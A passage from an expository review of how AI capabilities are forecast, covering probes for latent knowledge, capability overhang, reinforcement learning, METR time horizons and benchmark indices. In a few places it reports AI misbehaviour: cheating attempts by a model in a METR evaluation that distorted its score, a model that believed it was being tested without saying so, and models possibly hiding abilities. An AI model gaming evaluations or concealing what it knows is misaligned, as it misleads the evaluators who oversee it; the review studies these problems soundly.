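For example, one question for Google's Gemma-2-9B was which company makes the Volvo B58, a bus. Two of the candidate answers were correct ("Volvo" and "Volvo Buses") and four were wrong, which makes eight pairs of a correct and a wrong answer. The model's probability of generating each answer ranked three pairs correctly, because the model strongly favored "BMW", the maker of an engine called the B58. Scores from asking the model to check each answer ranked five correctly, and the probe ranked all eight.

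Gekhman and colleagues tested three models on about 1,700 questions about spouses, authors, manufacturers and record labels, sampling 1,000 answers per question. The probe's K was on average 40% higher than that of the best external method (for example, 0.70 instead of 0.50). The gap was 57% for Gemma but only 14% for Llama-3-8B, largely because Llama was good at checking answers when asked. The estimate therefore depends on which external methods the researchers tried, and a better external method would reduce it.

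For 9% of questions, the probe ranked the correct answer above every wrong candidate, even though the model never produced it in 1,000 attempts.

### Whether the model or the probe supplies the answer

Even a probe that passes a control task can succeed by detecting something other than the answer, such as how hard the question is. Ashuach, Gretz and colleagues tested for this in *Masked by Consensus* (2026) by training probes on one model's activations to predict whether another model would answer correctly. In tests with three models of similar size and five sets of questions on facts and mathematics, these probes often did about as well as probes trained on the answering model's own activations.

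The models were right or wrong together on about 80% of factual questions and 75% of mathematics questions. When Ashuach and colleagues looked only at questions where the models differed, the model's own activations had an advantage of about 5% on facts and none on mathematics. The factual result suggests that the activations contain something specific to the model. The mathematics result gives no reason to think that the probe detected more than the difficulty of the problem.

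Question difficulty can't explain Gekhman and colleagues' result, because their probe ranked answers to the same question. The probe is also unlikely to have merely learned to prefer typical answers. The correct examples in its training data were answers the model gave by default, so a probe with that preference would have given low ranks to answers the model never generated.

Other evidence is weaker. When Villuri and colleagues had models write their own conclusions, ten simple features of the visible text, such as length and format, predicted correctness at least as well as probes did. The models often failed by writing fragments, which anyone can detect without examining the model's internals.

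Probes for truth also transfer poorly. *The Trilemma of Truth in Large Language Models* (Savcisens and Eliassi-Rad, 2025) reports that common methods do not find a truth direction that carries over reliably to new settings, and that they sometimes do worse than prompting the model. Orgad and colleagues found that a probe trained on one kind of task rarely beat the model's output probabilities on a different kind. A forecaster would therefore need a new probe, and a new set of questions with known answers, for each ability.

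### Representations that a network can use

Karvonen (2024), in *Emergent World Models and Latent Variable Estimation in Chess-Playing Language Models*, showed that a model can have abilities that its behavior doesn't show. He trained a transformer with 50 million weights to predict the next character in the records of 16 million human chess games. Strong and weak players choose different moves, so predicting well depends partly on the players' skill. A probe could tell whether a player's Elo rating (a standard measure of chess skill) was below 1550 or above 2050 with 90.5% accuracy, compared with 69.3% for a probe on a network with random weights.

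Karvonen then computed a skill vector, in one method by subtracting the average activations in low-rated games from those in high-rated games. He added the vector to the network's activations and had the network play 5,000 games against the chess program Stockfish at its weakest level. In games that began with 20 random moves, the network's win rate rose from 16.7% to 43.2%. Subtracting the vector lowered it to 5.9%.

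The network learned to imitate players, so it may treat a chaotic opening as a sign of weak players and make weak moves itself. The edit did not teach it any chess, so the result is clear evidence of capability overhang.

In games with the normal starting position, however, the edit raised the win rate only from 69.6% to 72.3%. Karvonen suggests that there was little room for improvement because the average rating in the training games was already above the network's level. The probe shows that the network estimates skill, but the probe's accuracy does not indicate whether an edit will raise the win rate by 26 points or by three.

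*Language Models Struggle to Use Representations Learned In-Context* (Lepori, Linzen and colleagues, 2026) describes representations that models mostly fail to use. Lepori and colleagues arranged unrelated words on a hidden grid and gave a model a long list of words generated by a random walk between neighboring squares. As the list grows, the model's activations for the words come to mirror the grid, so that neighboring words have similar activations. They call a representation deployable in a given context if it affects the model's response there and inert if it does not.

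They first asked four open models (three Gemma 3 models and one OLMo 2 model) for a valid next word. The models usually gave one when the list was part of their own unfinished reply. They struggled when the list was in the user's message and they had to start a new reply, even though their activations mirrored the grid just as well.

A harder task added examples of a rule, such as replacing each word with the one two squares below it, and asked the model to apply the rule to a new word. The best result among the open models was only about 40% on a four-by-four grid. Some models exceeded 75% when the prompt instead stated the coordinates of every word, so the rule was not the main obstacle. Neither longer lists nor worked examples of the whole task helped. Four reasoning models from 2025, including GPT-5 and Gemini 2.5 Pro, did better when the words lay on a line, but their accuracy fell sharply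 on grids.

The two studies' results may differ because of what training rewarded. Estimating a player's skill improves the prediction of nearly every move, so training favored later layers that used the estimate. A hidden grid of arbitrary words is new to the model, and its later layers may never have learned to use anything like it. This explanation is a conjecture, but a forecaster can test whether a representation causally affects the model's behavior before treating a high probe score as a sign of overhang.

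### How much cheap methods recover

In the logic problems, Villuri and colleagues found that the model's scores for "yes" and "no", one step before its output, contained information about validity that its answers did not show. They subtracted the "no" score from the "yes" score and called the difference the margin. The margin ranked valid conclusions above invalid ones with an AUC-ROC of 0.887, but it was positive for every problem, so the model always said "yes".

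Moving the threshold raised accuracy from 50.0% to 81.0%. For each of the 30 argument structures, the cutoff was chosen on the other 29 and tested on that structure. Putting four solved examples in the prompt had nearly the same effect (81.4%), mostly because the examples shifted the margin until about half of the values were negative.

The probe's AUC-ROC was 0.964, only 0.076 above the margin's. The difference shrank to 0.010 in a model with 4 billion parameters and 0.008 in one with 8 billion. Anyone who could see the output probabilities could therefore have recovered most of the latent knowledge on this task.

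Comparing the probe with the margin also shows which methods are likely to work:

- If both are good but the answers are bad, a new threshold or a few examples should help.
- If only the probe is good, a new threshold will not help, and recovering the answer requires access to the activations.
- If both are near chance, there is nothing for these methods to bring out.

Villuri and colleagues found the last pattern on a task of following directions around a grid. The smallest model could not track paths of four to six steps, and its margin scored 0.54 and its probe 0.58.

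Wrong answers to trivia questions are harder to fix. By default, the three models in Gekhman and colleagues' study answered 21.2% of the questions correctly on average. Sampling 1,000 answers per question and letting the probe choose one raised this to 23.7%. Adding the right answer to the list when the model had not produced it raised accuracy to 32.0%. Choosing more carefully among samples cannot recover this last 8.3-point gain, because it comes from answers that the probe would choose but the model almost never generates.

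### What reinforcement learning adds

Developers can also bring out a model's abilities by training it further. To improve reasoning, they often use reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards (RLVR), which rewards a model when a program confirms that its final answer is right. If RLVR only teaches a model to use abilities it already has, the large gains from it indicate how much overhang the base model (the model before this training) contained. If RLVR also creates new abilities, measurements of the base model will underestimate what the model can do after training.

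Researchers often test this with pass@k, the share of problems that a model solves at least once in k attempts. A model that succeeds on a problem with probability p per attempt solves it within k attempts with probability:

1 − (1 − p)ᵏ

If a model has a 1% chance of solving a problem on each attempt, it will probably fail on its first try but has a 92% chance of succeeding at least once in 256 tries (pass@256). Training that raises the chance per attempt to 60% greatly improves first-try accuracy but barely changes pass@256. *Curriculum Reinforcement Learning Can Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs* (2026) describes an earlier comparison in which RLVR often produced this pattern and sometimes lowered pass@k at large k. The paper explains that RLVR learns from successful attempts, so it has nothing to reinforce on problems the model never solves.

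By contrast, *Understanding Diversity Collapse in RLVR via the Lens of Overtraining* (2026) reports that some problems a base model failed in all 256 attempts became solvable during training. This is evidence of new ability, but it is not conclusive. A model with a 0.1% chance of success per attempt would fail all 256 attempts 77% of the time, so the base model may have been able to solve some of these problems, but only rarely.

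*New Skills or Sharper Primitives?* (2026) argues that RLVR creates new skills by making a model more reliable at small steps it can already do, which lets it combine them into longer solutions. The survey *Reward Modeling for Reinforcement Learning-Based LLM Reasoning* (2026) considers it unresolved whether RLVR creates new skills, and says the effect seems to depend on how close the base model already is to solving the task.

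Venhoff, Arcuschin and colleagues (2025), in *Base Models Know How to Reason, Thinking Models Learn When*, studied the same question by changing activations. They compared nine base models with versions trained to reason at length. From the trained model's activations, they identified 5 to 15 kinds of reasoning step, such as checking an intermediate result. For each kind, they found a vector that makes the base model take that step. The base model then solved mathematics problems while the trained model determined which vector to add and when.

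For the four models trained only with reinforcement learning, using the vectors recovered about 76% of the gap in accuracy between the base model and the trained one. In the largest of them, with 32 billion weights, accuracy on school mathematics problems was 69.5% for the base model, 95.5% with the vectors and 97.2% for the trained model. The vectors affected only about 5% to 12% of tokens, and replacing them with random directions made the base model worse. For the other five models, which had learned at least partly by imitating worked reasoning, the vectors recovered an average of about 11% of the gap.

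This is good evidence that base models can already carry out many of the steps that reinforcement learning makes them use. But the method cannot measure overhang in advance, because it needs the trained model both to supply the examples for fitting the vectors and to determine where to apply them. Knowing when to take a step may be a large part of the skill, and a forecaster with only the base model would not have that information.

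Bangera and Gupta (2026), in *RLVR Sharpens the Pencil, Not the Mind*, looked for internal changes during RLVR training. They studied 13 checkpoints of a 1-billion-parameter OLMo 2 model on school mathematics problems. Its first-try accuracy rose from 0.580 to 0.613. At each checkpoint, they planted arithmetic errors in correct solutions and trained probes to detect them. For errors that added 3 to a number, the probes' AUC-ROC stayed between 0.798 and 0.840, which is within random variation. They conclude that RLVR changed the model's output but not its internal representation of reasoning errors.

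If the model already had the relevant ability and training only brought it out, the probe's score should stay flat. But it would also stay flat if training had improved something the probe doesn't measure, such as understanding the question or choosing a method, since detecting a planted error is only one part of solving a problem. In additional runs with more data, the probe reached 0.983 at the best layer, leaving little room for improvement there.

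One control slightly favors the first explanation. Bangera and Gupta trained the same kind of probe to distinguish early checkpoints from late ones. The probe worked well at the final answer (0.93) but was near chance at the reasoning steps, so the method can detect change and found little in the reasoning. However, a linear probe can miss changes in how the network processes the same information. The earliest checkpoint also came after 200 training steps, so the comparison excludes any internal change before then.

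The study's better evidence of overhang is behavioral. At the first checkpoint, the model solved 94.5% of a sample of problems at least once in 256 attempts, although it solved only 58% on its first try. Some of the extra successes may be lucky guesses, and using them requires a way to recognize the right answer. The success rate over 256 attempts (pass@256) later rose to 96.9%, but that is only three more of the 128 sampled problems, which is too small a rise to show that the model gained or kept ability.

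### From a decoded gap to a forecast

To turn a decoded gap into a forecast, a forecaster needs to know what share of such gaps people have recovered before. One simple measure is a recovery ratio:

r = (score after elicitation − ordinary score) / (score implied by the probe − ordinary score)

A ratio of 1 means the method brought out everything the probe could read, and 0 means it brought out nothing. No study described here proposes this measure, but the published scores are enough to calculate it for a few cases. For trivia, the score implied by the probe is the accuracy when the right answer is always on the list, and for logic it is the probe's own accuracy.

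| Task and model | Ordinary score | Implied by probe | After elicitation | Recovery ratio |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Trivia, Llama-3-8B | 22.1% | 34.5% | 25.4% | 0.27 |
| Trivia, Mistral-7B | 18.8% | 33.9% | 22.0% | 0.21 |
| Trivia, Gemma-2-9B | 22.7% | 27.6% | 23.7% | 0.20 |
| Logic, Qwen3-0.6B | 50.0% | 89.8% | 81.0% | 0.78 |
| Logic, Qwen3-4B | 93.2% | 95.0% | 92.7% | −0.28 |

The elicitation method for trivia was choosing among 1,000 samples, and for logic it was moving the threshold. The three trivia ratios are similar, which is encouraging, but three models are far too few to rely on. The ratio for the smaller logic model is much higher, so a ratio from one task and method can't be applied to another. The last ratio means little because the initial gap was under two points.

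Suppose a new model of similar size answers 20% of comparable trivia questions correctly, and the probe implies 32%. A forecaster who took the probe at face value would expect a gain of 12 points. If sampling and selection achieve 0.20 to 0.27 of that gain, the forecast is 22.4% to 23.2%. This forecast applies only if someone uses that method, and it does not include a date.

The gap in K would have been a poor predictor of the gain from sampling and selection. Gemma's gap was much larger than Llama's (57% against 14%), but Gemma gained only 1.0 point, while Llama gained 3.3.

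A usable forecast would need ratios from many models and tasks, including cases like Lepori and colleagues' grids, where information could be decoded but prompting did not bring it out. If researchers published only the successes, the average ratio would be too high. The forecaster would have to fix the probe, the elicitation method and its budget in advance, and give a range rather than a single number. The ranges could then be checked against later results. Those meant to contain the true score 80% of the time should do so in about 80% of cases.

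Forecasters would also have to check whether the probe improves on a forecast made from output probabilities alone, since its advantage nearly disappeared in the larger models Villuri and colleagues tested. Most of the evidence on factual and logical knowledge comes from models with fewer than 10 billion parameters.

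## Internal measurements compared with behavioral trends as forecasting tools

Forecasters can't measure the activations of a model that doesn't exist yet, so they usually extrapolate from the test results of earlier models. These extrapolations have a mixed record, and internal measurements are worth making for forecasting only if they improve on them.

### Time horizons

The best-known trend comes from METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI systems. *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Software Tasks* (2025) introduced its central quantity, the 50% time horizon. This is the length of task, in human working time, that a model completes half the time. METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* describes the procedure:

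1. Skilled people, with about five years of relevant experience on average, attempt each task. METR takes the geometric mean of the times of those who succeed.
2. The model attempts each task six times, with software tools.
3. METR fits a curve for the model's chance of success against the human time t.
4. The horizon is the value of t at which the curve crosses 50%.

The curve has the form:

p(t) = 1 / (1 + (t/h)^β)

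Here h is the 50% horizon and β sets how steeply success falls as tasks get longer. If h is 16 hours and β is 1, the model has an 80% chance of succeeding at a four-hour task, so its 80% horizon is four hours.

The horizon measures task difficulty, and the model usually finishes much faster than a person would. The horizon also averages over very uneven results. GPT-5 had a horizon of about 2 hours and 17 minutes, but on tasks that take a person between 90 minutes and three hours, it always succeeded on about a third, always failed on another third, and had mixed results on the rest.

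The 2025 paper estimated the time horizon of OpenAI's o3 at about 110 minutes and found that the horizon of the best models had doubled about every seven months since 2019, possibly faster since 2024. *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, November 2026) updated METR's results with much longer tasks. *AI Can Now Finish a Week's Worth of Human Work* (Faisal, 2026) relays a report that recent models such as OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra can finish tasks that take a person about a work week, and that the horizon doubles about every 3.6 months.

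### A combined index and scaling laws

Individual benchmarks saturate, meaning the best models score near the maximum and the test no longer separates them. Epoch AI, a research organization that tracks AI progress, therefore combines more than three dozen benchmarks into one scale, the Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI). A model needs at least four benchmark scores to get a rating. GPT-5 scores 150 on the index.

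Epoch AI estimated that the best score rose by about 8 points a year before April 2024 and by about 15 points a year afterward. It later estimated a rise of 14 points a year since September 2024, when OpenAI released the first reasoning models, which write out long chains of reasoning before they answer. Models not trained to reason this way improved by only 6 points a year.

The index can also give a rough time horizon for a model that METR has not tested. Naam's *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong* describes a rule of thumb that five ECI points correspond to one doubling of the 80% horizon. At 14 points a year, the horizon would double about every 4.3 months, close to the measured trend.

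A single overall score doesn't show differences between subjects. Lee's *GPT-6 Astra leads on math benchmarks, but not on software engineering* gives Astra the highest overall score, 166. Astra scored 170 on mathematics but 164 on software engineering, where Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.1 scored 167.

Developers also forecast from the size of a training run. A language model's loss L, its error at predicting text, falls smoothly as the computation C used in training grows. A common approximation is:

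L(C) = E + a · C^(−b)

Developers predict a large model's loss by fitting a curve to smaller runs, with one term for the error that no amount of computation removes. Loss is easier to predict than abilities, which can stay flat and then jump. Ruan, Maddison and Hashimoto (2024), in *Observational Scaling Laws and the Predictability of Language Model Performance*, dealt with this by fitting curves across about 100 public models. They found that performance depends on a small number of underlying capabilities, and that families of models differ in how efficiently they turn computation into those capabilities. They could predict how well models such as GPT-4 would do as agents from their results on simpler benchmarks.

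A performance trend is hardest to extend when every existing model still scores at chance. In *Predicting Emergent Capabilities by Finetuning*, Snell, Wallace and colleagues (2024) found that fine-tuning on a task makes the jump in performance appear in less capable models. They fine-tuned small models on varying amounts of data and fitted a curve that predicts when a larger model will manage the task without fine-tuning. In tests on four benchmarks, including MMLU and a set of school mathematics problems, the method in some cases correctly predicted whether models trained with up to four times as much computation would have the ability. It is an important alternative to probing because it lets a forecaster detect some unexpressed ability from behavior alone, though it requires the model's weights or a service for fine-tuning it.

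### How the forecasts turned out

In *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)*, Cotra (2026) reviewed a forecast she made in January 2026, before joining METR. She had expected the longest 50% horizon to reach 24 hours by the end of the year. By March she thought this was much too low, because Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6 had already reached about 12 hours. Naam describes the opposite error in AI 2027, a scenario the AI Futures Project published in 2025. In its fast version, AI would already be completing tasks that take people months.

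The table compares these forecasts with simple extensions of the published trends. The extensions of METR's trend start from o3, released in April 2025, and run to September 2026, when OpenAI released Astra. The extension of the ECI trend starts from GPT-5, released in August 2025.

| Forecast | Predicted | Reported |
|---|---|---|
| METR trend, doubling every 7 months | About 10 hours | About 40 hours |
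| METR trend, doubling every 4 months | About 35 hours | About 40 hours |
| Cotra, for the end of 2026 | 24 hours (20th to 80th percentile: 15 to 40) | About 40 hours by November |
| AI 2027, fast version | Months | About 40 hours by November |
| ECI trend, 15 points a year | 166 points | 166 points |

The ECI result is impressive because Epoch estimated that rate well before Astra existed. But it comes from one model and one starting point, and extending the same rate from o1, an earlier OpenAI model, gives 168.

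The horizon outcomes are less certain because they come from a new set of tasks, and Faisal notes that most of the human completion times for those tasks are estimates. Even so, the seven-month trend probably underestimated the horizon by a factor of about four, because the growth rate had changed. The four-month row benefits from hindsight, since a forecaster in April 2025 could not have been sure that the faster rate would last.

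A trend alone doesn't show when it will change, so forecasters need a theory to predict that. *METR Time Horizons*, an analysis of METR's January 2026 update, estimated growth of about ten times a year, or a doubling every 3.6 months. It predicted slower growth in 2026 or 2027, once reinforcement learning made up a sizeable share of the computation that developers buy. The rate reported in November shows no slowdown yet.

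### Where behavioral measurements fail

METR warns that its measurements above 16 hours are unreliable with the older set of tasks. When a model succeeds on nearly every task, the task length at which its success rate would fall to 50% is at the edge of the data or beyond it. METR (2026) had enlarged the set from 170 to 228 tasks, and the number that take eight hours or more from 14 to 31, but there were still too few long tasks. Opus 4.6's 12-hour estimate had a 95% confidence interval of 5.3 to 66 hours.

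Time-horizon estimates also depend on how evaluators score cheating. In METR's June 2026 evaluation of OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol, the horizon was 11.3 hours if METR counted cheating attempts as failures and more than 270 hours if it counted them as successes, as eWeek's *METR Test Finds OpenAI GPT-5.6 Sol's Long-Task Score Hinges on Scoring Rules* (2026) reports. With a four-month doubling time, that difference equals about a year and a half of progress. When METR (2026) discarded those attempts, several informative long tasks had no data left, and the estimate became 71 hours, with an interval from 13 hours to 11,400 hours (more than five years of full-time work).

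METR did not consider any of these numbers robust. It judged from other benchmarks and the long-term trend that the model was not significantly beyond the state of the art. This was sensible, but METR was using the trend in place of a measurement, so its judgment was not independent evidence that the trend had continued.

Even a precise horizon may not transfer to ordinary work. METR's older tasks are self-contained and have answers that a program can check. OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026) estimates that in October its agents completed 46% of its researchers' tasks that would take a person two to four hours, far less than a work week. The success rate ranged from 79% for monitoring training runs to 25% for writing code for the systems that run finished models. Naam puts the 80% horizon on real tasks at about 16 minutes at OpenAI, after his adjustment for ambiguous tasks and faulty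 tools, and nine minutes at Google. He calculates that horizons inferred from the ECI are 33 and 41 times longer, respectively.

These gaps affect the level of a forecast more clearly than its direction. OpenAI's agents completed 23% of two-to-four-hour tasks in March and 35% of four-to-eight-hour tasks in October, so the length of task they could do at a fixed success rate more than doubled in seven months. Naam argues that growth at the 80% success level was far slower than the benchmarks imply. Forecasts of real work should extend the trend in real work, but those data cover less than a year.

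Tasks that require judgment are even harder to measure. METR asked models to design new evaluations for its staff to use, but the staff found none of the evaluations useful, according to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026). Faisal adds that Anthropic's Opus 5.5 was "borderline above the bar" on this task, while every model a year earlier was clearly below it. METR has only a few such tasks, so the rate of improvement is hard to predict. Hong (2026), in *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?*, tested six models on Epoch's own work. None met the standard Epoch sets for its employees, not even the two with the highest ECI scores.

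### Internal measurements that change with scale

Several internal measurements also change as models grow, so a forecaster could extend them in the same way as behavioral trends. In *Language Models Represent Space and Time*, Gurnee and Tegmark (2023) trained linear probes to read the coordinates of places from the activations of Meta's Llama 2 models. For places around the world, the probes explained about 88% of the variation in coordinates using the 7-billion-weight model and 91% using the 70-billion-weight model. For places within New York City, the figures were about 22% and 36%.

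The usefulness of such a curve depends on the content being probed. The probe for world places was already near its ceiling, so its score would barely change with a tenfold increase in model size, while the New York probe's score could still improve. Neither curve has a known relationship to an ability that forecasters care about. A model with more accurate coordinates may plan better journeys, but the study did not test that, and the coordinates may partly reflect word associations in text.

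Another approach compares models with each other, which avoids the need to know the true state. Huh, Cheung and colleagues (2024), in *The Platonic Representation Hypothesis*, propose that different networks converge on similar representations as they improve, because they all learn about the same world. To compare two networks, they take each item in a dataset and find its k nearest neighbors in each network's activations. The alignment score is the average overlap:

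alignment = (1/N) · Σᵢ |S_A(i) ∩ S_B(i)| / k

S_A(i) is the set of neighbors of item i in network A. If k is 10 and two networks share two neighbors for every item, the score is 0.2.

Huh and colleagues found that, among 78 image models, those that did well on more tasks had more similar internal representations. Language models that predicted text better also had representations more similar to those of image models when both processed matching captions and pictures. The highest similarity score between a language model and an image model was only about 0.16 out of 1, and they leave open whether that counts as strong alignment.

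"The Platonic Representation Hypothesis" reports that language models more closely aligned with image models scored higher on two benchmarks. Scores rose roughly linearly with alignment on a test of common sense, while on school mathematics they stayed low and then rose steeply. The second pattern would be useful for forecasting, because alignment was already rising while the math scores were still low. But text prediction improved along with alignment, so the ordinary language-modeling loss might have given the same forecast.

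Protein models are a useful comparison because laboratories can determine a protein's true structure. Lin, Akin and colleagues (2023), in *Evolutionary-scale prediction of atomic-level protein structure with a language model*, trained networks with 8 million to 15 billion weights to fill in hidden amino acids in protein sequences. Perplexity, which is roughly the number of amino acids still plausible at each hidden position, fell from 10.45 in the smallest network to 6.37 in the largest. The larger networks' attention patterns also indicated more accurately which amino acids touch in the folded protein, although the networks were never trained on structures. The behavioral measure (perplexity) and the internal one (contact accuracy) improved together, which supports the idea that better prediction builds better world models but gives forecasters little reason to prefer the internal measure.

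In 2025, Li, Fan and Zhou went further in *Grokking in LLM Pretraining?* and estimated generalization from training data alone. They studied OLMoE, an open model with 7 billion weights in which each layer contains 64 small sub-networks, called experts, and sends each token to eight of them. As pretraining continued, the routes that training examples took through the experts became simpler and more similar to one another, even after the loss on those examples had stopped improving. Two measures of these changes tracked the model's improvement on mathematics, code and knowledge benchmarks.

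This result is attractive because it doesn't depend on a test that could saturate or leak into the training data. But as with Jin and Rinard's probes, a correlation within one training run is weak evidence of predictive value, especially for a different model. The method also applies only to mixture-of-experts models.

### A test of whether internals add anything

A fair comparison would ask how much an internal measurement improves a good behavioral forecast. It could work as follows:

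1. Put a series of models in order of release and set the later ones aside.
2. On the earlier models, fit a forecast of some ability y from behavioral data x, such as date, computation and benchmark scores.
3. Fit a second forecast that also uses the internal measurement w.
4. Use both to predict the later models, then compare the errors.

With straight-line forecasts, these are:

behavior only: ŷ_B = a + b · x

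behavior and internals: ŷ_BI = a′ + b′ · x + c · w

improvement = 1 − Σ(y − ŷ_BI)² / Σ(y − ŷ_B)²

Suppose the first forecast misses three later models by 6, 4 and 8 points, and the second misses them by 3, 4 and 5. The sums of squared errors are 116 and 50, so the improvement is 1 − 50/116, or about 0.57. A negative value would mean that the internal measurement made the forecast worse.

The measurement w has to come from a model's predecessors or from an early checkpoint. If it comes from a checkpoint, the behavioral forecast should also use that checkpoint's results, including the probabilities it assigns to correct answers and its scores after light fine-tuning. Otherwise the forecast based on w would use newer information than the behavioral forecast.

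The forecaster also has to choose the internal measurement in advance. Billa tested four geometric measures besides RankMe and found none to be a reliable precursor. The rank of the gradients, for example, changed too late for most tasks. Picking the best of several candidates afterward can make a useless one look good. If 20 worthless measurements each independently have a 5% chance of passing a test, the chance that at least one passes is 64%.

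No study described here has compared internal measurements with behavioral trends as forecasting tools on a series of later models. Huang and colleagues came closest when they compared causal features with output probabilities, but they looked at single answers from one existing model.

Even if well run, the test would have little power at the frontier. Suppose the internal measurement truly gives the better forecast for 65% of models. With eight held-out models, it would have to give the better forecast for at least seven before the probability of doing that well by chance fell below 5%, and this would happen only 17% of the time. The chance of passing would be a little over half with 40 models and about 90% with 100.

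Successive models also aren't independent data points. In *dprkay's Shortform* (2026), LessWrong user dprkay redrew a chart of scores for Anthropic's models from METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) and argued that some entries are probably checkpoints of the same pretrained model. Naam reports that METR estimated Anthropic's internal capability index rose 1.9 times as fast after October 2025 as before. dprkay found that a one-time jump followed by growth 1.63 times as fast as before also fit the points quite well. If so few points can't determine the slope of one behavioral trend, they are unlikely to show whether adding an internal measurement improves the forecast.

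Anthropic also redacted most of the evidence that METR found most informative. An outside forecaster who can't see a developer's benchmark data is even less likely to get access to its models' activations.

Changes in design and training make the problem worse. A probe trained on one model can't simply be reused on the next, which may represent the same fact along a different direction. Expert routing can't be measured in a model without experts. Reinforcement learning could also break the relationship between w and y. In Bangera and Gupta's experiment, a model got better at mathematics during this training while the probes' scores hardly changed. Much of the progress since late 2024 coincided with reinforcement learning, so an internal measurement calibrated on pretrained models might have missed the acceleration in the ECI.

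Researchers could avoid some of these difficulties by training many small models that vary in data, design and training method, and holding out all the models of certain designs for testing. They would then have enough models for a meaningful result, but they would still have to show that it holds for larger models.

### Choosing between them

The best argument for behavioral trends is that they measure something close to what forecasters want to know. Using them requires no theory of how a model works, and they still apply when architectures change because every model produces outputs. When a benchmark saturates, researchers can add harder tasks, as METR did. Forecasts based on behavioral trends have been wrong by large factors, but people can find these errors by comparing the forecasts with later results. Internal measurements have no comparable record of forecasts made in advance.

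The best argument for internal measurements is that long tests give little information. An agent that works for days on a software project produces one pass or fail, but the program it is editing passes through thousands of states that a researcher could probe for in the agent's internals. From a few dozen runs, she could estimate how the agent's tracking of those states gets worse as the work gets longer, without paying people to complete the same projects. Internal measurements might also help when cheating distorts the score, by showing whether an answer depended on the problem or on a flaw in the scoring. Both uses are conjectures that would need to be tested in experiments.

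It is reasonable to use behavior wherever a good test exists and internal measurements only where one doesn't, but internal measurements fill fewer of the gaps than they seem to. METR's judgment tasks, for example, are hard to score because there is no agreed answer, and a probe for how promising a research direction is would need the same missing answers as labels. Internal measurements are more useful when the true state is known but a full test is too long, too expensive or too dangerous to run, or when a model may be hiding what it can do.

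Even there, the forecaster has to learn how internal scores relate to behavior from cases she can test. For long software projects, she could measure state tracking and success on tasks of one to eight hours, check that state tracking improves forecasts of success, and then apply the relationship to tasks of several weeks. The relationship might change for these longer tasks, as it did for the taxi network on long rides, and she could find out only by running some of them.

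## Tracking world-model probes during a frontier training run

To forecast an ability from internal measurements, a developer has to take them during training. It must choose domains, build labeled test sets, save checkpoints, record activations, train probes, compare the scores over time and act on the result. Getting labels and making scores comparable between step 10,000 and step 1,000,000 are harder than recording and storing activations.

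### Domains and labels

A developer would choose an ability to forecast, then find a domain that the ability depends on and whose states a program can compute, such as the variables and files in a software project. It also needs a comparison domain that the ability does not depend on. If probes improve as much for chess positions as for files, the gains probably reflect general training progress.

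*Shifting Mechanisms* (2026), a study of how transformers retrieve information from their input, uses a program to write its prompts, so the researchers know every label in advance. Each prompt places 20 objects in 20 lettered boxes, one sentence per object. One probe predicts the sentence's position in the list from the activations at each box's letter. A control probe predicts which object is in the box from the same activations. The objects change position from prompt to prompt, so the position does not reveal the object. The researchers trained each probe on 1,000 prompts and tested it on 1,000 others.

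A tracking test would also need questions that are too hard for the current model, so that its scores, unlike those on Xun's probes, have room to rise. A developer could make the box test harder by moving the objects several times before asking where they are.

In open-ended domains, such as judging whether a research plan is promising, no program can supply the labels. *Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations* (Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni et al., 2026) describes a partial remedy that needs no labels. The method trains two copies of a language model together, one that turns an activation into a short text and another that tries to reconstruct the activation from that text. In Anthropic's audit of Claude Opus 4.6, it revealed cases where the model believed it was being tested but did not say so.

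These texts are hard to turn into a trend because they don't come with scores. The training rewards accurate reconstruction, not true statements about the domain, and *White-Box Interpretability*, a summary of one of Anthropic's system cards, warns that the technique may produce made-up claims. A developer could still use the texts to identify facts the model seems to represent, then build a labeled test for those facts.

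### Checkpoints

Networks change quickly early in training, so researchers often double the step count between checkpoints. For the first stage of OLMo 3's pretraining, *Tracing Morphology, Semantics, and Divergence in Language Acquisition* (2026) used checkpoints at steps 1,000, 2,000, 4,000 and so on up to 1,024,000, then at closer intervals until the end at step 1,413,814. The gap between steps 512,000 and 1,024,000 covers over a third of the stage, and the researchers could not tell when within it an ability appeared. A developer that wants to date abilities more precisely should also save checkpoints at regular intervals.

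The files themselves can be wrong. Xun found that a widely copied set of checkpoints for the 2.8-billion-weight Pythia model had identical weights under different step labels. An independent report placed the duplicates between steps 0 and 6,300. A researcher who used those files would see no change for thousands of steps and then a jump, which could pass for a sudden gain in ability. (Billa's measurements on the same model did change within the first 1,000 steps, so they probably came from intact files.)

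Xun caught this error by computing a hash, a short code that depends on a file's whole contents, for every checkpoint. If two training steps have the same hash, at least one file is mislabeled. File sizes and successful loading tests don't reveal the error. Hashing takes little computation, and a developer should run this check on its own files too.

### Storage and computing costs

Suppose a network has 8,000 activations per token at one layer, each stored in 2 bytes, and the test set contains a million tokens:

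1,000,000 tokens × 8,000 numbers × 2 bytes = 16 GB per checkpoint

Storing one layer's activations for 50 checkpoints would take 800 GB, which fits on an ordinary drive, and storing ten layers would take 8 TB. By comparison, the weights of a trillion-weight model, at 2 bytes each, would take 2 TB per checkpoint. Running the test on all 50 checkpoints would process 50 million tokens, while a large pretraining run processes trillions. Neither storage nor compute is therefore the main obstacle for a modest test set.

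The compute reported for research studies is also small. *When Probing Accuracy Saturates, Fragility Resolves* (2026) probed 37 checkpoints of a 1-billion-parameter OLMo 2 model and 20 of a 7-billion-parameter OLMo 3 model. The probing and the paper's other main experiments took about six hours in total on Apple hardware. Xun's study of 48 Pythia checkpoints, which involved both probing and editing activations, took about 240 hours on a machine with two data-center GPUs.

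*Fast and Accurate Probing of In-Training LLMs' Downstream Performances* (Liu, Lun and colleagues, 2026) describes a probe that predicts, before a model writes anything, whether it will answer a question correctly. Evaluating a 7-billion-weight OLMo 3 checkpoint took 47 minutes when the model wrote out its answers and three minutes with the probe. For a version that writes long chains of reasoning, the probe was 232 times faster. But to label the roughly 29,500 training questions, Liu and colleagues first had to sample eight answers to each, about 236,000 in total.

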